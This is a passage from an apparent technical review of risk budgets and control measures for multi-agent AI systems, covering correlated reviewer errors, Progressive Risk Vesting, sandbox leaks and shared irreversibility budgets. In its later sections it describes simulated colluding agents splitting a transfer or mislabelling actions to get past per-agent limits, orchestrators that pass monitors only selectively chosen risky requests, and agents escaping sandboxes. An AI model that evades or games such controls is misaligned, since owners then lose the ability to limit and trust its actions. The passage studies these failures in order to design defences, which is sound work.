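For deletions, an owner can set a rule that any specific evidence of use blocks the deletion until someone has checked it. Suppose three reviewers find no use of a table and a fourth finds the yearly billing job that uses it. A majority vote would delete the table, although the fourth reviewer has the only evidence that matters. The choice of rule matters even when reviewers err independently. If three reviewers each miss 5% of dangerous deletions, a majority vote approves 0.7% of them, compared with 0.0125% if any one reviewer can block a deletion. Letting one reviewer block causes more false alarms, but requiring a file name or log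 entry as evidence would help limit them.

### The claim that voting tolerates a correlation of 0.99

*The Six Sigma Agent* proposes having several agents do each small task and vote on the result. It aims for 3.4 errors per million actions, a manufacturing standard, with agents that each err 5% of the time. The paper states that with 11 agents, the system could tolerate an error correlation of about 0.99. If that were right, owners could largely ignore everything above.

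The paper's own bound contradicts the claim. Let p be one agent's error rate, and let q be the error rate of the vote if the agents are independent. With probability ρ, the agents all share one result, which is wrong with probability p. Otherwise they err independently. The vote's error rate is therefore at most

(1 − ρ)q + ρp.

With p at 5% and ρ at only 0.1, the second term alone is 0.5%, or 5,000 errors per million. That is nearly 1,500 times the target, and adding agents does not reduce it because N does not appear in that term.

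The 0.99 comes from a mistake in the algebra. Setting the bound equal to the target error rate, t, and solving for ρ gives

ρ = (t − q) / (p − q).

The paper gives (p − t) / (p − q) instead, which is the formula for 1 − ρ. With 11 agents, q is 5.8 per million, so the system misses its target even with no correlation. With 13 agents, q is about 1 per million, and the system meets its target only if the correlation is no higher than about 0.00005.

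The paper reports a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. Under the paper's own bound, that correlation allows an error rate of about 0.4%, or 4,000 per million. Yet the paper reports that its system reached 3.4 errors per million on three business applications. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require checking about 880,000 actions, even if none contained an error.

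Even the bound is too optimistic for some kinds of correlation, because it assumes one all-or-nothing shared cause. Suppose instead that about 1.5% of tasks are hard, and each agent errs on 60% of the hard tasks and 4% of the others. The average error rate is still 5% and the correlation is still 0.1. But on yes-or-no decisions, a vote of 13 agents is wrong about 1.2% of the time, more than twice the bound of 0.5%.

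The system also starts with five agents and adds more only when the vote is contested. If four or all five give the same wrong answer, it adds no more. Even with independent errors, four or more of the five would be wrong on about 30 actions per million, which is nine times the target if their wrong answers match. Correlated errors make these mistakes much more common.

Voting helps with errors that vary at random from one attempt to the next, but the paper acknowledges that voting cannot correct a bias that every agent shares. An owner should estimate how much of the error is shared before adding more votes.

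### Different models

The most common remedy, using models from different companies, helps less than people tend to expect. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges, equivalent to 1.93 independent ones. This was slightly less than the full panel, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

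Gorbett and colleagues measured how diversity affects a pair of checkers. They tested 15 openly available models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

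The formula for ρ explains why the gain is small. Rearranged, it gives the rate at which two checkers both miss a problem:

p₁₂ = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Lower correlation reduces only the second term, while a more accurate checker usually reduces both. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of dangerous deletions and their misses have a correlation of 0.36:

| Change | Both checkers miss |
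|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| Correlation falls to 0.26 | 3.3% |
| One checker's miss rate falls to 5% | 2.9% |

An owner choosing a second checker should therefore look at its accuracy first. Replacing a strong second checker with a weaker one from another company could easily increase the number of errors that the first and second checkers both miss.

Mixing different models helps when they are about equally good. Chen compared votes among three models of similar accuracy with votes among three answers from the best one, and the mixed group scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average. On a mathematics test where the models' errors were more correlated, the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance. When Chen combined models without matching their quality, a majority vote of three did worse on average than its best member, by 2 points on easier questions and 10 on harder ones.

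Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to choose which models to combine. They compressed responses from 38 models, separately and in pairs. Responses with a similar structure compress better together, so the results, corrected for length and mix of characters, show how differently two models construct their text. Groups of five models chosen to differ in this way gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of equal ability. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning helped less. The study used ordinary benchmark questions, so it is uncertain whether the method would work for agents that use tools.

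Mixing models has a clearer benefit for numerical estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked ten small open models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. Averaging repeated estimates from one model reduced the error by only about 6%, because nearly all the error came from the model's consistent bias on each question. Averaging one estimate from each of five different models gave an error 26% lower than the typical member's, and the average was more accurate than the best member alone. On questions with a single right answer, the best mix of five was right 83.2% of the time, while its strongest member was right 86.8% of the time. These results suggest that an orchestrator should get estimates of outage risk from several models, even if it leaves the final check to the most accurate one.

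### Different settings and contexts

Raising a model's temperature, the setting that makes its output more random, is an easy way to get varied answers. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, it lowered the correlation between one model's runs and made it more likely that at least one was right, but it did not make voting more accurate because the extra variety was spread over wrong answers. Thirty copies of the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.53 independent agents. Kohli also found that rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options or raising the temperature barely changed the effective number of judges.

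The evidence on reasoning is mixed. Asking Kohli's judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between them from 0.39 to 0.46. But in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, the two models that reasoned before answering were less correlated with their own copies than the other models were. Those two models gained 3 and 7 percentage points from voting among 30 copies. This may be because a model's reasoning varies from run to run, while different models tend to make the same reasoning mistakes.

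Giving agents different contexts is a larger change than rewording a prompt. Anthropic predicts that it would make them behave more differently but did not test this. One of its experiments offers indirect support. Anthropic searched 15 software projects for security flaws, once with separate agents assigned to particular parts of the code and once with 45 agents that shared a forum and chose where to look. The separate agents found 21 flaws. The group's much larger search found 266 but missed nine of those 21, even though both searches used the same model. The searches differed in several ways, including the amount of computation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of context.

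### Different tools and evidence

Manrique and colleagues conclude that grounding answers in authoritative sources improves reliability more than consensus does. They did not test this, since none of their models could look anything up, but their hardest questions support it. Some concerned a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and another concerned a court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data, so a vote among the models could not supply the missing information.

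The same reasoning favours checking deletions against independent evidence. A second model that repeats a subagent's code search will miss any program kept outside the code it searches, but the database's access log would show that program. None of the studies here measures how much this lowers the correlation between errors, and two different sources can still miss the same program. A 30-day log would not show the yearly billing job, and a code search would miss it too if another team keeps its code.

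How often two checks miss the same errors affects how high each step's error rate can be. With one subagent, two steps and one check that misses 10% of errors, each step can go wrong 1.25% of the time without exceeding the owner's limit. A second check of the same quality would raise this to 12.5% if its misses were independent of the first check's. If the two checks' misses had a correlation of 0.36, it would raise it only to about 3%.

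Without an independent check, an orchestrator can still use the correlation to reduce a large loss. In the 20-fix example, it could install one fix, wait long enough for a fault to appear, and install the rest if none does. If the instructions contain a wrong version number, the first fix will fail and the system will lose $5,000 instead of $100,000. For an irreversible deletion, the trial has to run on a copy.

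## Dividing a risk budget down a tree of agents

The simplest way to divide the owner's 1% limit on outages is equally, giving either 0.25% to each of the four subagents likely to take an irreversible action or 0.05% to each of the 20 subagents.

The 0.05% share is safe however many subagents act, but it leaves most of the limit unused. Four subagents could use only 0.2% between them, and none could make a deletion with a 0.1% risk, even though the owner would approve it.

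The 0.25% share suits a run with the expected number of requests, but that number varies. If each subagent independently has a 20% chance of needing an irreversible action, the average is four per run, but 37% of runs have five or more. A run with eight could carry a 2% risk. Averaged over many runs, the chance of an outage would still be at most 1%, because runs with few requests offset those with many, which may satisfy some owners. But that average holds only while the mean number of requests stays at four, and it doesn't limit the risk in a run where a shared trigger makes all 20 subagents act.

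### Why adding the shares works

Both divisions rely on the union bound, also called Boole's inequality:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ).

Here, each A is the event that one subagent causes an outage. Imagine 10,000 runs in which each of four subagents causes an outage 25 times. Those 100 failures can affect at most 100 different runs, so at most 1% of runs have an outage. If two subagents fail in the same run, fewer runs are affected. This limit doesn't depend on why the subagents fail, so it holds whether their errors are independent or have a shared cause.

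The bound is almost exact for rare, independent failures. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), a review of planning under probability limits, warns that it can be quite conservative when failures are correlated or the shares are badly chosen. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) gives an example of badly chosen shares from control engineering. When the controller divided a 3% limit equally, the true chance of failure stayed well below 3%. Optimising the shares brought it close to the limit.

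Aircraft engineers also use equal shares. According to *AC 25.1309-1B*, certification guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, British officials wanted Concorde's systems to cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million flight hours. Adding up the probability of every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that there were at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each one a rate of one in a billion hours. The guidance warns that meeting this number is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. It also warns that the estimate for one failure condition often assumes that several systems fail independently, which engineers have to check. Estimates for agents need the same check. Subagents' risks can be added up even if their failures are not independent, but the 0.25% estimate for one subagent may assume that two reviewers miss different problems.

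### Unequal shares and a price for risk

Some actions are worth more risk than others. *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2010) treats risk as a commodity that agents buy. In its example, two drones fight a forest fire under a 0.1% limit on the chance of losing either one. Both work better at low altitude, where the risk is higher, but the water tanker gains more from flying low than the reconnaissance drone does. The best plan therefore gives most of the risk to the tanker.

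To find the shares, a program sets a price per unit of risk. Each agent then chooses the amount of risk, Δ, that minimises its own cost plus the price times Δ. If the agents' choices add up to more than the limit, the program raises the price, and if they add up to less, it lowers the price. In Ono and Williams's simulations with eight agents, this method found the shares in 38 seconds, compared with 319 seconds for a single central calculation.

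Suppose four subagents in the maintenance system make these requests:

| Request | Value to owner | Chance of an outage | Value per 0.1% of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old backups | $1,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| Drop an unused table | $3,000 | 0.4% | $750 |
| Clear archived logs | $600 | 0.3% | $200 |
| Merge two databases | $800 | 0.5% | $160 |

Together the four requests carry a risk of 1.3%, which exceeds the owner's 1% budget. The best combination within the budget leaves out the logs and is worth $4,800. Dividing the budget into equal shares of 0.25% would allow only the first request, worth $1,000.

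Setting a price on risk would not produce that combination. At any price below $160 per 0.1%, all four subagents would go ahead, which is too much risk. Just above $160, the merger drops out, and the remaining three are worth $4,600. Ono and Williams's method assumes that demand changes smoothly with price, as it does when a drone can fly a little higher, but a subagent can't merge half a database. With only four requests, an orchestrator can compare all 16 combinations if it sees the requests at the same time.

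### Charging for authority instead of agents

In practice, requests arrive one by one from a tree of agents that is still growing. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes a method for this case called Progressive Risk Vesting. For example, a coding agent repairing a live service might start subagents to diagnose the fault and draft a patch, and those subagents might start their own specialists. Most of them work in a disposable copy of the code. The system doesn't risk an outage until one of them asks for permission to deploy the patch.

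The method therefore separates creating agents from granting them authority. Every agent starts in a sandbox, where external controls prevent the harm that the owner wants to limit. A program called the governor holds the risk budget. It deducts from the budget when it approves an irreversible action or gives an agent a tool that makes one possible, which Wang calls activation.

If the system instead charged 0.25% for each new subagent, four subagents would use up the 1% budget before anyone knew whether they needed to act. Charging at activation lets the orchestrator start all 20 and use the budget only for the four that act. Wang proves that, with the same charges and rules, every plan that fits the budget under charging at creation also fits it under charging at activation, because the agents that act are a subset of the agents that exist. The comparison assumes that a charge at creation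 is never refunded, even if the agent finishes without acting, so the advantage over a system with refunds would be smaller.

The procedure has these steps:

1. Start the orchestrator and all its descendants with sandboxed tools only.
2. When an agent requests an irreversible action, fix the details so that nobody can change them later: who is asking, its place in the tree, the action, its arguments and its scope.
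3. Apply the fixed rules on permissions and destinations. If the request breaks one, refuse it or ask a person to narrow it.
4. Calculate an upper limit on the chance of harm, taking into account everything that led to this request.
5. If that figure is more than the budget left for this branch of the tree, refuse the request or ask for a narrower one.
6. Otherwise, subtract the figure from the budget and authorise one execution, in a single transaction.
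7. Keep the charge once the action has started, whatever the result, and treat every retry as a new request.

An agent cannot change the budget or provide the governor's risk estimate for its own request. A request approved by a person is still charged to the budget, because it goes through the same steps. If an agent gets a tool for an hour instead of a single use, the charge has to cover everything it could do with the tool in that hour.

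The governor needs to keep the charge even when a deletion proves harmless, because the owner has already taken the risk. If it restored the 0.25% after every success, the system could make 100 such deletions, with a 22% chance of at least one outage, and the budget would never fall below 0.75% until an outage occurred.

### Passing the budget down

The governor can hold the whole budget, or agents can hold parts of it. An agent with balance B can spend s on its own actions and give balances B₁, B₂ and so on to agents it starts, as long as

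s + B₁ + B₂ + … ≤ B.

For example, the orchestrator could keep 0.4% of the 1% risk budget and give 0.6% to a database subagent, which could then keep 0.4% and give 0.2% to a helper. The three amounts add up to 1%, and the total would stay the same however many levels the tree had. An instruction to "stay below 0.6%" would only set a threshold. The subagent could copy it to ten helpers, whose combined risk could then exceed 0.6%.

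Passing balances down can leave budget where no agent needs it. If the helper never acts, another subagent that is 0.1% short still can't use the helper's 0.2%. Wang reduces this problem by giving purely sandboxed agents no risk balance. Keeping the budget in one place avoids the problem, but then every request has to go through that place.

### Why the total stays within the cap

Let δ be the owner's cap, and let aᵢ be the charge for the i-th approved action. Wang's proof requires that, given everything the governor knows just before approving an action, the chance that it causes harm is at most aᵢ. The rest follows in four steps:

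1. The governor may charge different amounts in different runs, depending on what has happened so far. Averaged over all those possible histories, the chance that action i causes harm is at most the average of aᵢ.
2. By the union bound, the chance that any of the first n actions causes harm is at most the sum of those averages.
3. The sum of the averages equals the average of the sum, a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ. The governor never lets that sum exceed δ in any run, so its average can't exceed δ either.
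4. This holds for every n, so it also holds for a run with no fixed end.

The proof doesn't require independent failures, a fixed tree or a known number of actions. The orchestrator can change its plan halfway through, start more subagents, or stop early because the results look bad.

The governor has to update its risk estimates as new evidence comes in. If the first deletion shows that the orchestrator has been working from an outdated list of tables, the other deletions based on that list are riskier than they seemed, and the governor has to raise their charges. If it keeps the original charges, the budget will still appear to balance, but the proof will no longer apply.

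### The order of requests

The cap holds whatever order the requests arrive in, but the value the owner gets depends on that order. In the example with four requests, if the database merger comes first and the logs second, they use 0.8% of the budget. The backups still fit, but the table does not, and the owner gets $2,400 worth of work instead of the maximum of $4,800.

One remedy is to set a minimum price for risk. At $300 per 0.1% of risk, the governor would refuse the merger and the logs whatever order the requests arrived in, approve the other two for $4,000, and keep 0.5% for later requests. Wang shows how to calculate one price for risk and another for computation when the types of agent, their average value and the number of further agents they start are known. If each extra subagent with authority adds less value per unit of risk than the one before, an agent should stop adding them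 once that value falls below the price of risk.

These prices come from a plan that stays within the budget only on average across runs, so the governor still has to enforce the cap in each run. The prices help it decide which requests should get the budget.

### When a correct estimate becomes wrong

The charge in step 4 of the procedure is the hardest part to get right, because a risk estimate can be accurate on average across all requests and still be wrong for the ones an orchestrator picks. In Wang's example, half of the possible actions are harmless and the other half each have a 2r chance of harm. A monitor that can't tell them apart reports a risk of r for each action, which is correct on average. If the parent agent can tell them apart and sends only the dangerous half to the governor, the true risk of every approved action is 2r.

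With r at 0.25%, four such actions would use the whole 1% budget while carrying a risk of up to 2%. This can happen without malice. An orchestrator trying to free disk space will favour large tables, which may also be the ones most likely to be in use. It might also do the easy clean-ups reversibly and request irreversible deletion only for the awkward cases.

Several levels of delegation can make the error worse. Suppose an action can cause harm only if three independent warning signs are all present, and each sign is present half the time. If the average risk across all actions is r, the one action in eight with all three signs has a risk of 8r. If each of three levels of agents checks for a different sign and escalates only the actions that have it, every action that reaches the governor has a risk of 8r.

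Selection can also make a system too cautious. If the parent in Wang's example sent only the harmless half, the governor would deduct r from the risk budget for actions with no risk and soon refuse safe work.

The remedy is to measure risk on the requests that reach the governor, with the same orchestrator and the same rules for choosing them. An owner would need about 1,200 such requests without an outage to show with 95% confidence that they cause one less than 0.25% of the time. At four requests per run and 250 runs a year, that takes more than 14 months, and a new model or a rewritten orchestrator prompt could make the old results irrelevant. Wang suggests calibrating separately within fixed categories of request, or using confidence limits that remain valid under continuous monitoring, but notes that changing conditions or a deliberate attack could make either method fail.

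For most owners, then, the charge will be a cautious guess rather than a proven limit. They can make it safer by basing it on the worst plausible category of deletion, such as "large table, in use within the past year", instead of the average deletion.

### When authority multiplies

Wang also asks how much risk builds up if agents can pass authority to other agents and nobody enforces a total. Suppose each agent with authority starts m sandboxed subagents on average, and each of those has a probability s of receiving authority. The authority reproduction number is

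R = ms.

R is the average number of agents to which each authority-bearing agent passes authority, much like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. It does not count agents that stay in the sandbox, so R can be below 1 even if each authority-bearing agent starts three subagents, provided that fewer than a third of those subagents receive authority.

Wang's model treats all authority-bearing agents alike. Each one independently causes harm with probability p, and there is no limit on the number of levels. If the number of agents receiving authority follows a Poisson distribution, the chance h that nothing ever goes wrong is the largest solution between 0 and 1 of

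h = (1 − p)e^(R(h − 1)).

The first factor is the chance that the first agent causes no harm, and the second is the chance that no branch below it does. The results for a local risk of 0.5% come from Wang. The middle figure in the last column comes from solving the same equation.

| R | Chance of any harm, p = 0.5% | Chance of any harm, p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1.0 | 9.68% | About 0.45% |
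| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

If each agent with authority passes it to an average of 0.6 subagents, the chains of authority tend to die out. The average number of agents with authority is 1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + …, or 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, so the total risk is about 2.5 times a single agent's risk, p. At an average of 1, the total risk is roughly proportional to the square root of p, so making each agent 500 times safer reduces the total risk only by a factor of about 20. At an average of 1.4, there is a 51.1% chance that the chain never ends. If it never ends, even very safe agents eventually cause harm, so making them safer hardly helps.

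No real system has infinitely many levels, and limiting the depth removes that floor. But a tree of limited depth can still be too risky, and a shared defect adds another floor. If there is a 0.5% chance that every agent has the same fatal bug, the total risk can't fall below 0.5% at any value of R.

The model gives a simple planning rule. If each authority-bearing agent uses r of the budget, the average total is r/(1 − R). Keeping this within δ requires

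R ≤ 1 − r/δ.

With a charge of 0.25% for each authority-bearing agent and a cap of 1% per run, a run can have at most four such agents on average, including the first. R, the average number of subagents to which each of these agents gives authority, can therefore be at most 0.75. If each agent starts 20 subagents, it can give authority to fewer than 4% of them on average.

The rule assumes that authority starts with one agent. If the orchestrator can't act itself and the governor approves four subagents at 0.25% each, those four use the whole budget, so none can pass authority on. If their actions carried only 0.1% each, they would use 0.4%, and R could be as high as 0.6.

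The rule also applies only to the average. At an R of 0.75, about 22% of runs in the Poisson model would have more than four authority-bearing agents, and a few would have many more. An owner can use the rule to design the system, but needs the governor to keep each run within the cap.

### What the candidate simulation adds

Wang's second numerical study tests whether charging at activation leads to better choices. In each of 200,000 simulated episodes, a parent agent creates several candidate solutions, sees a noisy score for each, and activates the one with the highest score. True quality lies between 0 and 1, and each candidate carries a computation penalty of 0.004. The risk budget is 5%, and each charge is 1%.

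Charging the risk budget when a candidate is created allows at most five candidates, while charging it when a candidate is activated allows any number. Wang used half of the episodes to choose 14. On the other half, average quality after costs was 0.6971 with five candidates and 0.7372 with 14, an improvement of about 6%.

Much of that gain comes from how the simulation is set up. The rule that charges at creation reserves 1% for every candidate, although the parent activates only one. A system that reserved 1% once, for the planned action, could also have created 14. The simulation also gives every activated candidate the same 1% risk, so it leaves out the selection problem that Wang describes elsewhere in the paper. If the highest-scoring candidates are also the riskiest, choosing from 14 could lead to a riskier action than choosing from five.

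Both of Wang's studies are synthetic, and neither used a language model. They illustrate the mathematics but do not show how often real agents cause harm or whether a governor could estimate their risk. Wang proposes testing the method in disposable coding environments and simulated banking tasks, measuring both catastrophic actions and completed work.

### When the sandbox leaks

Progressive Risk Vesting allocates no risk to sandboxed agents, on the assumption that they cannot cause the harm in question. But real sandboxes do fail, and even small chances of failure add up across agents. If each of the 20 subagents has a 0.01% chance of escaping its sandbox and causing an outage, the total risk is up to 0.2%, a fifth of the owner's budget. Reserving that much lowers the equal share for each of the four irreversible actions from 0.25% to 0.2%.

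With 100 subagents, the leaks alone could use the whole 1%. Creating 14 candidates for each of the four actions would take 56 agents and up to 0.56 percentage points of the budget, leaving as little as 0.11 points per action on average. Searching for a better deletion script could therefore leave too little budget to run the script.

The accounting is easy to repair. If ε is the chance that a sandboxed agent causes harm and n is the number of agents, the governor should require

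nε + a₁ + a₂ + … ≤ δ.

It deducts a small amount from the risk budget when each agent is created and the rest when the agent is activated. The union bound covers both kinds of event, so the total stays within δ. The bound holds even if one faulty firewall setting exposes all 20 subagents at once. In that case the chance of at least one leak could be as low as 0.01%, but a leak from every subagent might do far more damage than a leak from one.

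Whether an agent counts as sandboxed also depends on which harm is being limited. A subagent that works on a copy of the customer database can't take the live service down, so its work doesn't need to count against the limit on outages. But if the owner also limits disclosure of customer data, reading that copy may itself be risky. A subagent that writes a faulty patch in its sandbox causes no outage until another agent deploys the patch, so the risk counted for deployment has to include the chance that the patch is faulty.

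### Three other ways to set limits down a chain

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) adjusts how much authority a subagent gets as conditions change. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the degree of delegation. At 0, the subagent only makes recommendations, and at 1, it acts without review. In between, the system blends the subagent's action with a standard one. Blending makes sense for quantities such as the size of an investment, but not for all-or-nothing actions such as deleting a table. A small neural network learns when to put more weight on safety, and the policy that sets α must keep the probability of a safe decision at least 1 − δ.

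This δ applies to each delegation decision, not to the whole run. At Sun's example value of 5%, four independent decisions could have a 19% chance of including at least one that is unsafe. To guarantee 1% for a run with 20 delegations, an owner would have to set δ at 0.05%, which brings back the problem of equal shares. Sun leaves open how the guarantee combines over several levels. The framework also doesn't cover a subagent that receives a task safely but carries it out unsafely.

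The first version of the paper has no experimental results. One of its main theorems, that more weight on safety produces a safer policy, largely restates one of its assumptions. Sun also divides responsibility among the agents in a chain and states that the shares add up to 1, but under the paper's formula they add up to the first agent's α. If the orchestrator delegates with an α of 0.8, the subagents' shares total 0.8. The missing 0.2 presumably belongs to the orchestrator, which kept that part of the decision, so an audit that followed the formula would leave out the orchestrator.

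*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) sets limits on resources such as tokens, calls to outside services, time and money. It describes two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Under the paper's rule, an orchestrator can divide its budget among subagents, but their shares can't add up to more than that budget. Unused budget goes back to a shared pool.

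In 50 trials with a three-agent research team, no allocation broke this rule. One agent still used 56,000 tokens from a budget of 40,000, because the system counts a call's tokens only after the call ends, so it can stop the next call but not the current one. An overrun of 16,000 tokens does little harm, but a governor that detected an overrun only after a deletion would be too late to prevent it, so Wang's method deducts from the budget before the action.

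Risk also differs from tokens in that nobody can measure how much of it an action, such as a deletion, has used. An agent can return tokens or risk budget it hasn't used, but a good outcome shouldn't earn a refund, because the action still used all the risk budget assigned to it.

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) avoids the union bound by calibrating a whole pipeline at once. Its method, Pipeline-Aware Split Conformal prediction, gives each stage a score that is higher when the stage's output is less trustworthy. It takes the highest stage score from each of a set of past runs with known answers, then sets a threshold above at least 90% of those maximum scores. If a new run comes from the same conditions as the past ones, all its stages will score below the threshold at least 90% of the time. Correlation between stages wastes none of the risk budget, because the maximum scores already reflect it.

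Kotte tested this on a three-stage system that finds names in news text, matches them to a knowledge base and classifies them. With a target of 90%, all three stages were within their thresholds in 96.4% of cases. Dividing the error allowance equally gave 93.4%, and calibrating each stage separately gave 86.5%, below the target.

At a target of 80%, the method reached only 76.6%, probably because the test data differed from the calibration data. When Kotte mixed the two sets and split them again at random, average coverage for the first stage rose from 86.0% to 90.2%, against a target of 90%. An owner could expect a similar shortfall after changing the model or the kind of work.

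The guarantee is also an average over all cases. Coverage was 82% in the hardest fifth of cases, which accounted for all the failures. An orchestrator that forwarded only those cases would have a failure rate of 18% instead of 3.6%, which is Wang's selection problem in real data. Kotte's guarantee covers a fixed pipeline, but not a tree that grows during the run or a parent that chooses among branches.

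| Method | What it limits | Where the limit applies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Risk Vesting | Chance of a specified harm | Whole run | How to get valid risk estimates and a secure sandbox |
| Safe Bilevel Delegation | Chance of an unsafe delegation | Each decision | The total for a run, and unsafe work by subagents |
| Agent Contracts | Tokens, calls, time and money | Whole tree | Chance of harm, and overruns within one call |
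| PASC | Chance that any stage exceeds its threshold | Whole run of a fixed pipeline | Growing trees, selected branches and changed conditions |

Only Progressive Risk Vesting limits the quantity that the maintenance system's owner cares about across a whole run while the tree is still growing. It needs a separate limit on computation, which Agent Contracts can provide, because sandboxed agents can multiply without using any of the risk budget. It also needs a running total that no agent can alter or bypass, such as the shared account in a trusted runtime that *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes.

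## Enforcing one limit on many agents at once

Most agent software checks actions one at a time, because such a check needs no information about other agents. Mohammadi uses a simulated purchasing department to show why these checks don't limit the total across agents. Fifty agents each buy supplies for one product line. Each can place orders of up to $50,000, with a cap on how often it orders. The owner accepts at most $250,000 in unrecoverable losses per trading day. Then a supplier's price alert makes it sensible for every agent to buy at once.

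On average, the company can recover three-quarters of an order's value. A $50,000 order therefore has an expected loss of $12,500, and 20 such orders use up the owner's tolerance. If all 50 agents place one, the expected loss is $625,000, even though every order is within its limit. As in the maintenance system, a stricter limit on each order would block harmless orders on a quiet day without limiting how many orders the agents place.

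Monitoring can have the same gap. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes the GTG-1002 incident, in which Anthropic's monitoring failed because someone deliberately split harmful tasks among a system of agents.

### How the irreversibility budget works

Mohammadi's remedy is a single running account of the losses that a group of agents may cause, kept by a trusted program outside the agents. The program charges each action's residual loss to the account. Residual loss is what the owner would still lose after every available cancellation, refund and repair. A cancelled draft, a completed order and a signed long-term contract can have the same face value but very different residual losses.

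Nobody knows the residual loss in advance, so the program charges the budget for a cautious estimate of it, the action's value-at-risk. In the simulation this is 52% of an order's value, because 95% of orders lose less than that. A $20,000 order uses $10,400 of the budget, although its expected loss is $5,000.

The program handles each order as follows:

1. It works out what kind of action the agent is proposing from the tool, the outside service and the contents of the request. It ignores any label that the agent supplies, and it gives an action it can't identify the highest charge that might apply.
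2. It calculates the charge.
3. It checks three accounts: the agent's, the workflow's (all the agents on the same job) and the owner's. If the charge would take any of them over its limit, the program refuses the order.
4. Otherwise, it reserves the charge on all three accounts in one transaction, so that two agents can't both claim the last $10,000.
5. It confirms the charge if the order goes through, and refunds it if the agent cancels or the company gets its money back.

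In the maintenance system, the three accounts could belong to the subagent, the run and the company. The company's account would also cover any other agent systems the company operates.

Progressive Risk Vesting, by contrast, never refunds an action that has started, because it charges for the chance of harm, not the remaining loss. Here a refund is correct because money the company has recovered is no longer at risk.

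A person can approve an order that doesn't fit the budget. The program then records it in a separate account and leaves the ordinary limit unchanged. An owner who wants $250,000 to be an absolute maximum has to add the two accounts together.

The bookkeeping is fast. Reserving and confirming a charge took 2.6 microseconds in a test on one machine, with all the data in memory. A system spread over several machines would be slower, because the machines have to coordinate before approving an action that might break the limit. Otherwise, two of them could use the same part of the budget.

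### What the simulation found

Each simulated run has 1,000 time steps, including a 50-step burst in which the price alert makes every agent 100 times as likely to order as usual. The 50 agents propose about 24 orders during the calm periods and 125 during the burst. Mohammadi ran each setting 300 times and also varied the number of agents while keeping the tolerance at $250,000.

| Agents | Average loss, limits on each agent only | Average loss, shared budget |
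|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | About 0.48 times the tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times the tolerance | About 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | About 0.48 times |

Without a shared budget, the loss grows in proportion to the number of agents, because each new agent adds its own orders. At that rate, the fleet would pass the tolerance at about 21 agents. The factor of 48 therefore follows from the simulation's settings and doesn't measure how real agents behave. But an owner who adds agents without revisiting the limit on each one will run into the same problem.

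With 50 agents, all 300 runs exceeded the tolerance without a shared budget and none did with one, so the true rate with a budget is probably below 1.3%. Losses under the budget stayed near 0.48 times the tolerance because the program counts 52% of each order's value against the budget, while the average loss is 25%.

The budget achieved this by blocking most of the burst, admitting about 17 of its 125 orders (14%). All routine orders placed before the burst went through, but those placed after the burst had used up the budget had to wait until the next budget period. Letting an approver admit up to 50 extra actions restored 93% of the work after the burst and added $75,000 of exposure.

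Average losses are less than half the tolerance, so an owner might want to raise the budget. Overdraws became more common only when the budget was more than 1.5 times the tolerance, but they occurred in up to 33% of runs when the budget was twice the tolerance.

A simpler control is a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once the observed losses reach the tolerance. In the simulation, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance if the breaker detected them immediately. If losses took 50 steps to appear, they reached 2.2 times the tolerance, almost as much as with no shared control. Some mistakes in the maintenance system would take far longer to appear. For example, if a subagent deletes a table that only a yearly billing job uses, nothing may fail for months.

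Mohammadi also simulated an attack in which colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass the limit on each order. The individual limits let the whole amount through. The shared budget let through $459,000, however finely the agents split the transfer, because the charge depends on the total value, not the number of orders. But that amount used about 95% of the budget and left honest agents with almost nothing.

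Further limits inside the budget reduced this problem. Capping each agent at 5% of the budget cut the transferred amount to $200,000. In another test, giving one workflow its own smaller account let a neighbouring workflow complete 89% of its work instead of 48%. Slower attacks are harder to stop. When the agents spread an attack over three budget periods, 72% of it got through because the budget refilled at the start of each period.

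### When the charges are wrong

The budget limits the sum of the charges, so it limits actual losses only if the charges are high enough. When Mohammadi halved every charge, 32% of runs exceeded the tolerance, and nothing in the account showed a problem. When the charges were four times too high, the agents could carry out only 5% of the value they proposed. Mohammadi recommends setting charges on the high side because an owner will notice blocked work and can correct it, although the system remains overly cautious until someone fixes the charges.

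Counting actions against the limit according to their type avoids some of that excess caution. On a mix of refundable and final orders, the agents could complete 1.8 times as much value as under a cap on face value, with the same safety. The advantage fell to 1.2 times as the types became more alike. Counting by type also created a new weakness, because 77% of runs exceeded the tolerance when colluding agents could pass off final transfers as refundable. The program therefore has to identify each action's type itself.

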